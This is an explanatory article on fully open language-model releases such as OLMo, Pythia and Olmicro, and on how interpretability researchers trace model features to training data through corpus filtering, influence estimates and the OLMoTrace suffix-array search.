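# Fully open training data and the tracing of language model features to their sources

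## What fully open training data is and what counts as a feature's source

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, which most companies that build such models do not publish. A few groups release *fully open models*, which come with their weights (the numbers that make up the network), full training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its OLMo models this way, and it released the first of them with a corpus called Dolma. Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, is an older example.

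Such releases are especially useful for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Researchers can often find the part of a model that responds to Texas, or to a repeated phrase. To find out how that part got there, they need to look at the training text, which for most models nobody outside the company that built them can read.

### How training turns text into weights

Before training, developers cut the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and give the weights random starting values. The training program then takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token (the *loss*), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Then it takes the next batch. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the standard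 version of this update in a form equivalent to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell(x_i;\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_1,\dots,x_b$ for the examples in the batch, $\ell$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the step. The number of steps is large. Pythia models went through 143,000 of them, at about two million tokens each. An Olmo 3 model's first stage ends at step 1,413,814, according to the checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

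That first stage is *pretraining*, and its text is the *pretraining corpus*. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then used 100 billion tokens for "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the models to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* shapes how the model responds. Developers finetune it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reward it for good answers to hard prompts. The stages overlap a little. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so a feature that looks like a product of post-training may have formed earlier.

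### What interpretability finds inside a model

A model computes intermediate numbers, called *activations*, as it processes text. A *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". Some of the features active while it produced this answer corresponded to Texas, although that word does not appear in the prompt.

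Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that represents the model's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. Given the activations at "Dallas", an SAE might use a few dozen of its hundred thousand entries, including one that a person would label "Texas". (Lindsey and colleagues used a related kind of network with 30 million features.) The dictionary depends partly on the SAE's random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random seeds, and the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a definitive list of the model's features.

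A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In the Dallas example, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervention. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" stayed about the same. When they swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked whether the model might have memorised a similar sentence, and found a direct shortcut alongside the two-step route. Their method cannot show whether that shortcut came from a particular sentence about Dallas and Austin. The example texts they used to label features came from public datasets, and such labels describe where a feature is active rather than what produced it.

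The *induction head* is especially hard to trace to a source. It is an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) that continues repeated patterns. After A B ... A, it raises the probability of B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that such heads apply this rule whatever A and B are, rather than storing a table of which words follow which. So an induction head is not "about" any sentence in the corpus. If it has a source in the data, the source must be something like the amount of repetition.

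### Why the weights alone cannot name a source

The final weights are the random starting values plus the sum of all the updates, and the finished model stores only that total. In Pythia's training, a web page of 500 tokens makes up about one part in 4,000 of a single batch, and there were 143,000 batches. The page's effect also depended on $\theta_t$, the weights at that step, and so on all the training before it. The same page would have changed the weights differently ten thousand steps later. Calculating the page's contribution requires both the page and $\theta_t$, and the finished model contains neither.

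Thudi and colleagues go further and argue that two datasets with no example in common could in principle produce the same weights. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient, so swapping one for another barely changes the update. They demonstrated such swaps on standard models and datasets. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from swapped batches with ordinary hardware noise, the small differences between identical runs that arise because processors may add numbers in a different order, but found that the errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor could therefore detect the swaps by recomputing training steps from the saved checkpoints and batches, but someone who has only the final weights cannot do this.

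Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's weights reveal about its training data in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They took a base model and a finetuned version of it, and searched public web text for documents whose gradients pointed from the base model's weights toward the finetuned model's. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, training on these documents lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) to 2.30, compared with 3.31 for randomly chosen documents and 2.01 for the original data. Yet the chosen documents were barely closer to the original data than the random ones were, with a measured distance of 1.329 compared with 1.331. The method can therefore help someone build a similar model, but it reveals little about what the original was trained on.

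### Four degrees of release

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models into those available only through an interface, those with open weights, and those with open weights, data, and code. For tracing features, it is useful to add a fourth group, models whose developers describe the training data but do not release it.

With *access through an interface only*, as with GPT-4 or Claude, outsiders send text in and get text out. They cannot compute activations, so they have no feature to trace. (The people who studied the Dallas circuit worked at Anthropic.)

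An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download but whose training data is not public. Outsiders can train SAEs on it and map its circuits. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) note in *Dolma* that the makers of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, which are all open-weight models, neither share their training data nor give enough detail to reproduce it. Some releases also omit the weights from an earlier stage of training. Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so outsiders cannot directly check whether one of its features existed before post-training.

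Developers may also publish weights along with *described data*. Meta documented how it assembled the data for the first LLaMA model, and Together Computer used the description to build an imitation, RedPajama v1. Word counts in an imitation may be close to those in the original, but searching the imitation cannot establish that a particular page was in the original.

A fully open model requires *full data*. The newest release of this kind is Olmicro, five small models that Ai2 published on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the release includes the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. "Full data" can mean either the pool of cleaned text or the mix drawn from it for pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues published both a pool of 9 trillion tokens and a mix of about 6 trillion, in which some documents may repeat. The mix is better for tracing a feature,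 because the model may never have been trained on a given document in the pool.

### Three senses of "source"

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and researchers have found a feature in it that promotes "Paris" in such sentences. People who ask where the feature came from may mean quite different things.

They may want a *textual source*, a training document that contains the same words as the model's output. To find one, they search the corpus for a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris". *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches the full training data of OLMo models for verbatim matches to their output, in about 4.5 seconds per response. A match proves that the sentence was in the training data, but not that the model needed it, because a corpus of trillions of tokens will contain many other passages that convey the same fact in different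 words. A feature also has no wording of its own, so they have to search for some output that the feature promotes.

A *statistical source* is a property of the corpus that correlates with the feature's presence. To find one, a researcher would count the documents that mention both France and Paris, do the same for Burkina Faso and Ouagadougou and many other pairs, and check whether the model has clearer features for the pairs with higher counts. Many pairs are needed because a single count can't show a correlation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Pythia*, using model accuracy instead of features. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to track the frequency of the relevant terms only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. As with any correlation, another factor may be responsible, because the corpus has more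 text of every kind about France and the France–Paris count may only be a proxy for that.

A *causal source* is training data whose removal or repetition would change the feature, and it need not mention France at all. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the passages behind the factual answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. An old-fashioned keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. An estimate based on gradients was better at finding passages that affect the answer, which they checked by training the finished model for one more step on each passage and measuring how the answer's probability changed. Many of the influential passages stated the fact, but others only reinforced a type of relation, a common entity or a name. By the same logic "The capital of Portugal is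 Lisbon" could be a causal source for the France answer, while any single sentence about Paris might make no difference because so many others would do the same job. (The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and with longer training, so the gap may be smaller in today's models.)

Taking one more step at the end of training only approximates removal. The direct test is to train again with different data. Biderman and colleagues did this for gender bias. They reran the last 7% and the last 21% of Pythia's training with most pronouns made feminine, and bias fell on the benchmark they were targeting. Features are harder to test this way than benchmark scores. If two SAEs trained on the same model can share only 30% of their features, a feature may be missing after retraining for reasons unrelated to the data, so the experimenter also has to measure how much the dictionary varies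 when the data stays the same. Induction heads are easier to test because Olsson and colleagues define them by their behavior on repeated random tokens, which anyone can check on any model with open weights.

### What each sense requires of a release

| Sense | Test for the France example | What the release must include |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Search for the sentence | The text that went into training |
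| Statistical | Count France–Paris pairs and compare with other countries | The text; to follow the feature over time, also the tokenised batches in order and the checkpoints |
| Causal | Remove or repeat passages, retrain, look for the feature again | All of these, plus the training code, its settings and its random seeds |

The text of a corpus alone can mislead about what a model was trained on. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, holds 334 billion tokens, but the models trained on only 300 billion, so the standard versions may never have seen some of it. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues published a script that shows the contents of every batch and urged people to use their tools for counting. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, likewise released what is needed to reconstruct each OLMo batch. They had joined documents end to end and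 cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. This matters for something like an induction head, because a phrase and its repetition can teach the model to copy only if both fall within one sequence, and checking that requires the batches as well as the documents.

Even when all the training data is open, gaps between checkpoints can make it unclear when a feature formed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of changes very early in training, does not use Olmo 3 because the model's first training stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, whereas Pythia has ten in that interval. If a feature forms in those steps, nobody can tell which part of Olmo 3's data came before it. Releases can also contain mistakes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out one size of Pythia because its checkpoints may not match the published data order.

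With the code and seeds, a rerun can start from the same random weights and take the batches in the same order, up to hardware noise. The remaining obstacle is the cost of computing, which Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million for their 32-billion-parameter model. That is too much to spend on retraining it to test a single feature. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model, by contrast, takes about a day on one eight-processor machine.

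Much interpretability research does not require access to the training data. Lindsey and colleagues established the Dallas circuit by intervening on the model, and the test for induction heads uses random tokens instead of a corpus. Which interpretability questions can researchers answer only with the training data?

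## Which language models are released with their full training data

Few groups have released models with their training text. Soldaini and colleagues list the early ones, including Google's T5 with the web corpus C4, the multilingual BLOOM with the ROOTS corpus, and several models trained on the Pile. Among models released this way, interpretability researchers have used Pythia most.

### From Pythia to Olmicro

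EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each model. It is still one of the best-documented releases for tracing, because the early checkpoints are close together and anyone can look up the contents of each training batch. But the models are weak by current standards, so researchers can't use them to trace the features behind abilities found only in stronger models. Ai2 points out that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

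The first OLMo models followed in 2024, together with Dolma. Ai2's *Open Language Model* lists more than 500 checkpoints for each model, one for every 1,000 training steps, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OLMo 2 was larger, with 7- and 13-billion-parameter models trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on up to 6 trillion, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2*. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides a separate set of checkpoints from early in the training of a smaller OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters.

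Olmo 3, released in November 2025, comes with a separate dataset for every stage of training. Dolma 3 covers pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage, and Dolci covers post-training. Ettinger and colleagues also published small samples of the mixes (150 billion tokens for pretraining, 10 billion for midtraining) for people who lack the compute to train on the full versions. One variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for correct answers. The team removed RL-Zero prompts that overlapped with the earlier training data, so a gain in that variant is less likely to come from questions the model had already seen. For the reasoning model in the December 2025 update, Olmo 3.1, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days with extra passes over the same dataset, so a feature that differs between the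 two versions reflects more training rather than new prompts.

The five Olmicro models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained them on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, then trained each one in two further stages of 100 billion tokens. It saved 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The models are small enough for a university group to retrain, but their design is unusual. Four-fifths of the layers are recurrent and carry forward a running summary of the text, while only one-fifth use full attention. Since an induction head is an attention head, findings about induction heads in Olmicro may not apply to models that use attention in every layer.

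Of the other current families, Marin is a Stanford project, and Apertus comes from a group of Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. LLM360 is a research collaboration. Its first model, Amber, came with its data arranged in training order, and its newest is the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, trained SmolLM3 mostly on datasets that were already public and published how it combined them. EleutherAI and its partners trained Comma only on the Common Pile, their corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text.

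These families differ greatly in ability, which limits the features that can be traced in each. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 Think scores 78.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, K2-V2 scores 70.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Apertus scores 0.1%. Olmo 3.1 Think or K2-V2 would therefore be a better choice for tracing features used in mathematical reasoning. Apertus would suit questions about less common languages much better, since its developers trained it on text in more than a thousand languages.

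| Family | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Route to the batches | Licence | Training text today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70M–12B | 300B | 154 per model | Published script | Apache 2.0 | Original host has withdrawn part of the Pile |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B, 7B | 2–3T | 500+ per model | Published code and data order | Apache 2.0; Dolma under ODC-By | Downloadable |
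| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B–32B | Up to 6T | Thousands in all | Published code | Apache 2.0 | Downloadable |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9T | All intermediate ones | Published code with a fixed shuffle | Apache 2.0 | Downloadable |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275M–2.7B | 0.4–5.1T | 1,707 in all | Published code | — | Downloadable |
| LLM360 Amber (2023) | 7B | 1.3T | 360 | Data already in training order | Apache 2.0 | Downloadable |
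| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3B | 11.2T | At intervals | Published recipe | Apache 2.0 | Spread over several public datasets |
| Marin (2025) | 8B, 32B | Up to about 13T | At intervals | Published code | Apache 2.0 | Spread over several public datasets |
| Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 15T | At intervals | Scripts that rebuild the data | Apache 2.0 | Users rebuild it with the scripts |
| Comma (2025) | 7B | 1T and 2T | At intervals | Published mix | Apache 2.0 | Downloadable |

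Even many checkpoints show only roughly when a feature formed during training. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model processes about 4.2 million tokens per step, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are separated by 4.2 billion tokens. That is about six million documents at the original Dolma's average length of about 700 tokens. If a feature is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, any of those documents could have triggered it, as could the gradual accumulation of all the earlier training data.

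### Can outsiders rebuild the batches?

Google engineers retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from scratch, using different software and chips from Ai2's (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*). They started with Ai2's weights from step 0, joined the documents end to end, cut the result into sequences of 8,192 tokens and shuffled these with a fixed seed. Their loss followed Ai2's published curve over 1.41 million steps and matched it at the end. The release is evidently complete enough for a well-funded outsider to repeat pretraining.

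It is not clear whether Ai2 trained its model on exactly the public data mix. Amirkhanyan and colleagues count that mix as one of two points where they simplified Ai2's recipe, which implies that Ai2's own run used slightly different data. But Ettinger and colleagues describe the published mixes as the actual tokens used in training. A researcher would do well to ask Ai2 which version of the mix it used before claiming that the model was trained on a particular page.

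A matching loss curve is also weak evidence that two models have the same features, because models with different starting weights can have similar loss curves. The Google team trained a second model from different random starting weights for about 50,000 steps, and its loss also followed Ai2's curve closely.

The loading code masks sequences with more than 32 repeated n-grams (runs of *n* tokens), so the model does not learn from them. This matters for induction heads in particular, because anyone who measured repetition in the published files alone would overestimate how much of it the model had to learn from.

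### How Ai2 built Dolma

Dolma shows especially well how web pages become training data, because Soldaini and colleagues recorded how much text each step removed. They reduced about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11 terabytes, which contain 3.06 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 81% of the tokens, and code from GitHub makes up 13%. The rest comes from Reddit, academic papers, Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books.

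A page on a travel site might contain the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." above a table of European capitals. The team used 25 of Common Crawl's 97 snapshots, from between 2020 and 2023, so the page can be a source only if it appears in at least one of those 25.

A language filter then keeps the page if a classifier gives it an English score of at least 0.5. This step removed 61.7% of the data. Some non-English text survives, for example in pages that mix languages, and a feature for French in an OLMo model probably comes partly from this text. A researcher who took the "English-only" label literally would not think to look for it.

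The next step removes duplicates. Discarding repeated web addresses removed 53.2% of documents, and discarding identical documents removed 14.9% of what was left. If fifty newspapers print the same agency report word for word, Dolma keeps one copy. Counts of statistical sources that are meant to explain something about the model should therefore come from the corpus, because the number of copies on the web can be many times higher.

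One of the quality filters applied next deletes every paragraph that does not end in punctuation. It keeps the sentence in the travel page but removes the rows of the table ("France Paris", "Portugal Lisbon"). An OLMo model may well have learned capitals from tables in Wikipedia or in code, but it is unlikely to have learned them from web tables like this one. Someone who saw the table on the live page would wrongly conclude that it was in the training data.

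Classifiers for hateful and sexual content then delete individual sentences, so two adjacent sentences in Dolma may have had another between them on the original page. The team tried two filter settings. The stricter one removed about a third of the text and generally gave better benchmark scores, but the team chose the looser one, which removed 5.5–7.3%, because they needed the tokens. A model trained on the stricter version would have had fewer examples from which to form features for abuse or hate speech.

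The pipeline also replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, or drops the document if it contains more than five of them. This affects very few documents, but a search for someone's email address can fail even though the page containing it was in the training data.

The last step for web text removes repeated paragraphs, which make up 18.7% of the total. It mainly targets standard passages, such as the author biography under every article. The program records paragraphs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can occasionally flag a new paragraph as a repeat, so a few unique paragraphs are removed as well. The effect is larger for induction heads, because with whole repeated paragraphs gone, much of the repetition left in the web text must be of names, phrases and sentences.

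The Dolma team treated each Reddit post and comment as a separate document, because small test models scored better that way than with whole threads. They also dropped comments of fewer than 500 characters. A feature that tracks whose turn it is in a conversation is therefore unlikely to come from Dolma's Reddit text.

Finally, developers mix the sources and may repeat the ones they value. Suppose 1,000 documents in the pool mention both France and Paris, and 100 of these are Wikipedia articles. If the mix includes Wikipedia twice and everything else once, the model is trained on 1,100 documents that mention both, counting repeats. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues repeat documents according to their estimated quality, so the number of repeats varies within a source, and an accurate count has to come from the final mix.

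The corpus also changes between versions. The figures above are for Dolma 1.6. Ai2 later released version 1.7, and models trained on it performed better. Dolma 3 added a large collection of scientific PDFs converted to plain text. Conversion errors can make an exact search miss a passage that a person would recognise in the original paper.

### Why most developers keep their data private

Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 plain-text books that was part of the Pile, did the most to show the legal risk of publishing a corpus. The books came from a pirate library, and most were still in copyright. In August 2023 the site hosting Books3 took it down after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. By then other developers had also used it, including Meta for the first LLaMA. Soldaini and colleagues wanted Dolma to imitate the data that other developers used, but they left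 out Books3 because of the lawsuits around it.

Anyone who publishes a corpus distributes copies of everything in it, which is a separate legal question from whether training on it is lawful. It also gives copyright holders a convenient way to check whether their work is there. The sums can be large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Even a careful developer cannot be sure of having nothing to worry about, since, as Soldaini and colleagues say, no existing tool reliably finds copyrighted material in a corpus of this size. (Dolma's own licence, ODC-By, covers the collection. It does not settle who owns each text inside.)

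Privacy is another reason not to release training data. A cleaned, searchable corpus makes it easier to find personal information that is otherwise scattered over billions of web pages. Dolma's team masked only three kinds of identifier, which they chose because simple patterns can detect them reliably, so the masking does not catch a sentence that gives someone's name and illness.

Competition is another reason companies withhold their training data. Choosing good data takes a lot of expensive trial and error. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) cites an internal estimate that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Publishing the data mix would give competitors much of what that work discovered. This concern better explains the secrecy of companies that sell access to their models than that of companies that give their weights away. Companies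 that already let competitors download the finished model have less to lose from publishing the mix, so legal exposure is probably the larger reason they don't.

### What the open-source definition and EU rules require

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the code, but not necessarily the training data. They must provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also say where others can get the public or purchasable data and describe the data they cannot share.

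The reason for this compromise is that some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be made public, and a strict rule would shut out every model trained on it. Critics replied that software is open source only if people can study and change what it was made from, and that for a model this includes the data. Only the critics' version helps with tracing, because two substantially equivalent systems can learn the capital of France from entirely different pages.

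The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. The rule for listing domains is lighter for small companies. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, so the Commission did not ask for a list of individual works.

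A researcher could learn from a summary like this that a developer had collected pages from a certain French newspaper, but not which articles, how many survived filtering, or how often the model was trained on them. The summary can show that a textual source is possible, and it might support a rough comparison of models whose developers relied on very different sites, but it cannot establish any of the three kinds of source. A model can therefore satisfy both sets of rules even if its features cannot be traced to their sources.

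### Gaps in full releases

The removal of Books3, which made up about 12% of the Pile's training mix, also made a once-complete release incomplete. The Pythia weights still reflect whatever the models learned from those books, and people who downloaded the file before its removal still have it. But anyone who searches a copy of the Pile without Books3 and fails to find a sentence cannot tell whether it was never in the training data or was in one of the missing books.

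Dolma could also lose text. Soldaini and colleagues promised tools for requesting the removal of data, and they accept some loss of reproducibility where keeping a text would cause significant harm to individuals. That seems right for the people concerned, but researchers tracing features should record the exact version they searched and ideally keep their own copy. Among the current model families, Comma is the least likely to lose training text, because its text is either licensed for reuse or in the public domain.

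Text written by other models leaves a different gap, because those models' own training data may be closed. Dolci contains synthetic examples with long "thinking traces", in which a model works through a problem before it answers. For Olmo 3's preference training, Ai2 used pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker Qwen model, and Qwen's training data is closed. A researcher might find a feature in Olmo 3 Think that becomes active when the model stops to check its arithmetic, and trace it to thousands of examples in which another model does the same. This is a good account of Olmo 3, and removing those examples and retraining would still test whether they caused the feature. But the researcher could not trace the habit back to particular human writing, or to its source in the other model's training data, if only that model's developer can search the data.

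The published dataset for reinforcement learning consists mainly of prompts, but training updates the weights using the model's own responses and the reward each one receives. Unless the developers saved all those responses, outsiders can only generate them again, and small differences early in the run can lead to different responses later.

### Will Ai2 keep training Olmo from scratch?

Much of this inventory depends on one nonprofit institute, Ai2, and by June 2026 there was open doubt about whether it would continue to train Olmo from scratch. Ai2 could instead start from another developer's open weights and train them further. That would be much cheaper, but the resulting model would inherit most of its features from a corpus that nobody outside that developer could read, even if Ai2 published all the data it added.

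The doubt had some basis. When Ali Farhadi stepped down as Ai2's chief executive, board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", but also said that work on Olmo would continue. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on post-training for Olmo, also left. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert wrote of a "rebuild" at the institute and judged that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind.

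Ai2's statements suggest that it plans to keep pretraining Olmo models. In May 2026, Iz Beltagy, the research lead of the Olmo team, listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans in Ai2's announcement of a new computing cluster. The cluster is part of a $152 million programme that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia fund. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) described new training software for models of up to about a trillion parameters as "one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo".

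Olmicro is firmer evidence, since Ai2 pretrained all five models itself and published the data. So the answer is yes for small models. For large models, there is so far a plan and the software to carry it out, but the cost Hilf described remains.

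## Searching the training text for a model's own words

The simplest way to look for a source in a published corpus is to search it for something the model wrote. One OLMo 2 model was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, so a program that read a billion tokens a second would need more than an hour to search for a single phrase. Researchers therefore index the corpus once and search the index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of index that Ai2's tracing tool uses.

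### How a sorted index finds a phrase

Infini-gram relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For example, in the seven-word corpus "the cat sat and the cat ran", we can number the words from 0 to 6, write out the text from each word to the end, and put the results in alphabetical order.

| Line | Starting word | Text from there to the end |
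|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 5 | cat ran |
| 3 | 1 | cat sat and the cat ran |
| 4 | 6 | ran |
| 5 | 2 | sat and the cat ran |
| 6 | 4 | the cat ran |
| 7 | 0 | the cat sat and the cat ran |

The middle column is the suffix array. The index stores only this array and the corpus, because the program can read the text in the right column from the corpus.

To count "the cat", the program finds the first and last lines that begin with those words. Sorting puts all such lines next to each other. Here they are lines 6 and 7, so the count is two, and the middle column gives their positions in the text (4 and 0). To find each line, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the line, and repeats with the other half. Doubling the corpus adds one step, and a trillion tokens take about 40 steps. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues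 measured about 20 milliseconds per count, whether the phrase was two tokens long or a thousand. Their index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position.

The program can also use the sorted order to find how much of a model's output occurs in the corpus. Suppose a model writes "the cat ran home". The corpus does not contain this phrase, but the program can find where it would go in the list, between lines 6 and 7. The phrase shares its first three words with line 6 and its first two with line 7, so the longest match from its first word is "the cat ran".

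No other line can contain a longer match. All lines that begin with "the cat ran" are together in one block. The new text also begins that way, so it belongs inside the block or at its edge, next to at least one line from the block. One lookup is therefore enough, whereas a naive program would search for "the", then "the cat", then "the cat ran", and so on until it found nothing.

The program repeats the lookup from every word of the output. Starting from "cat", it finds "cat ran"; from "ran", it finds "ran"; and from "home", it finds nothing. The first two matches lie inside "the cat ran", so the program drops them and keeps only the longest, which is called a *maximal* match.

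### From a model's answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace, Ai2's tracing tool, first finds all the maximal matches in an answer. A match may not run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

A long answer contains a great many matches, and most are phrases like "one of the most". The second step keeps the rarest. For each match, or *span*, the program multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and it keeps the spans with the lowest products. The number it keeps is

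$$K = \lceil 0.05 \times L \rceil$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens. For an answer of 458 tokens, 0.05 × 458 is 22.9, so it keeps 23 spans. Suppose one span consists of five common words, each of which makes up a fiftieth of the corpus. Their product is about 1 in 312 million. Another span has only two words, but each occurs once in 100,000 words, so the product is 1 in 10 billion and the shorter span ranks first. The OLMoTrace team originally ranked spans by length, and found that this led to less relevant documents.

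Because $K$ depends only on the answer's length, the number of highlighted spans does not reliably indicate how much the model copied. An entirely original answer of 458 tokens could have 23 highlighted spans if it contained that many short matches.

Next, the program retrieves up to ten passages for each span. If a span occurs more than ten times, the program picks ten passages at random, so a researcher who wants every occurrence has to query the index directly.

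The fourth step merges passages from the same document and joins overlapping spans into one highlight. The joined highlights can mislead readers. If one document contains "built for the 1962" and another contains "the 1962 World Fair", the tool highlights "built for the 1962 World Fair" even if no document contains the whole phrase. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out this problem in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* Their version of the tool, SimpleTrace, joins two spans only if the corpus contains the joined text.

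Finally, the program ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. A document $d$ receives the score

$$\sum_{w \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{d}\right)}$$

The query $q$ consists of the user's prompt and the model's answer, and $f(w,d)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in document $d$. $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ gives more weight to words found in fewer of the retrieved documents. The fraction limits the benefit of repetition, so with the common setting $k_1 = 1.5$ and a document of average length, ten mentions of a word count only about 2.2 times as much as one. The term $|d|/\bar{d}$ compares the document's length with the average, and the constant $b$ sets how much the score penalizes long documents. A page that shares a phrase with an answer about Seattle and also discusses Seattle will therefore rank above one that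 shares only the phrase.

For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. In a test on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, with answers that averaged 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds.

The team also tested whether the documents were relevant, on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). With early settings, a human expert's scores averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. GPT-4o scored the same results slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but mostly agreed with the expert about which were better. The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the settings, which raised the averages to 1.82 and 1.50. These final scores may be slightly too high, because the team chose the settings that raised them. Even so, more than a third of the first documents scored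 below 2, meaning they were on a different or broader topic, or gave too little information to tell.

### What a match establishes

*OLMoTrace* gives three examples of how people might use the tool. In one, an OLMo model wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the training data. The reader can usually open the original web page and judge how reliable it is. The match alone does not show that the claim is true or that the model learned it from that page.

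In another example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the line "I'm going on an adventure". The tool found the line in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, so the model did not invent it, although the rest of the story may be new. The fan fiction may not be the source, because the line is also famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit* and many other pages quote it.

In the last example, the model solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its solution included a calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210, and this calculation appears word for word in the post-training data. The model could therefore have recalled this step without calculating anything, but the match does not show whether it did. One could test this by checking whether the model also gets a similar calculation right when it does not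 appear in the data.

The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output. Yet it justifies searching for shared wording by saying that documents with the same wording are likely to have influenced the output. That assumption looks unreliable, since Chang and colleagues found that keyword search and influence estimates often select different passages.

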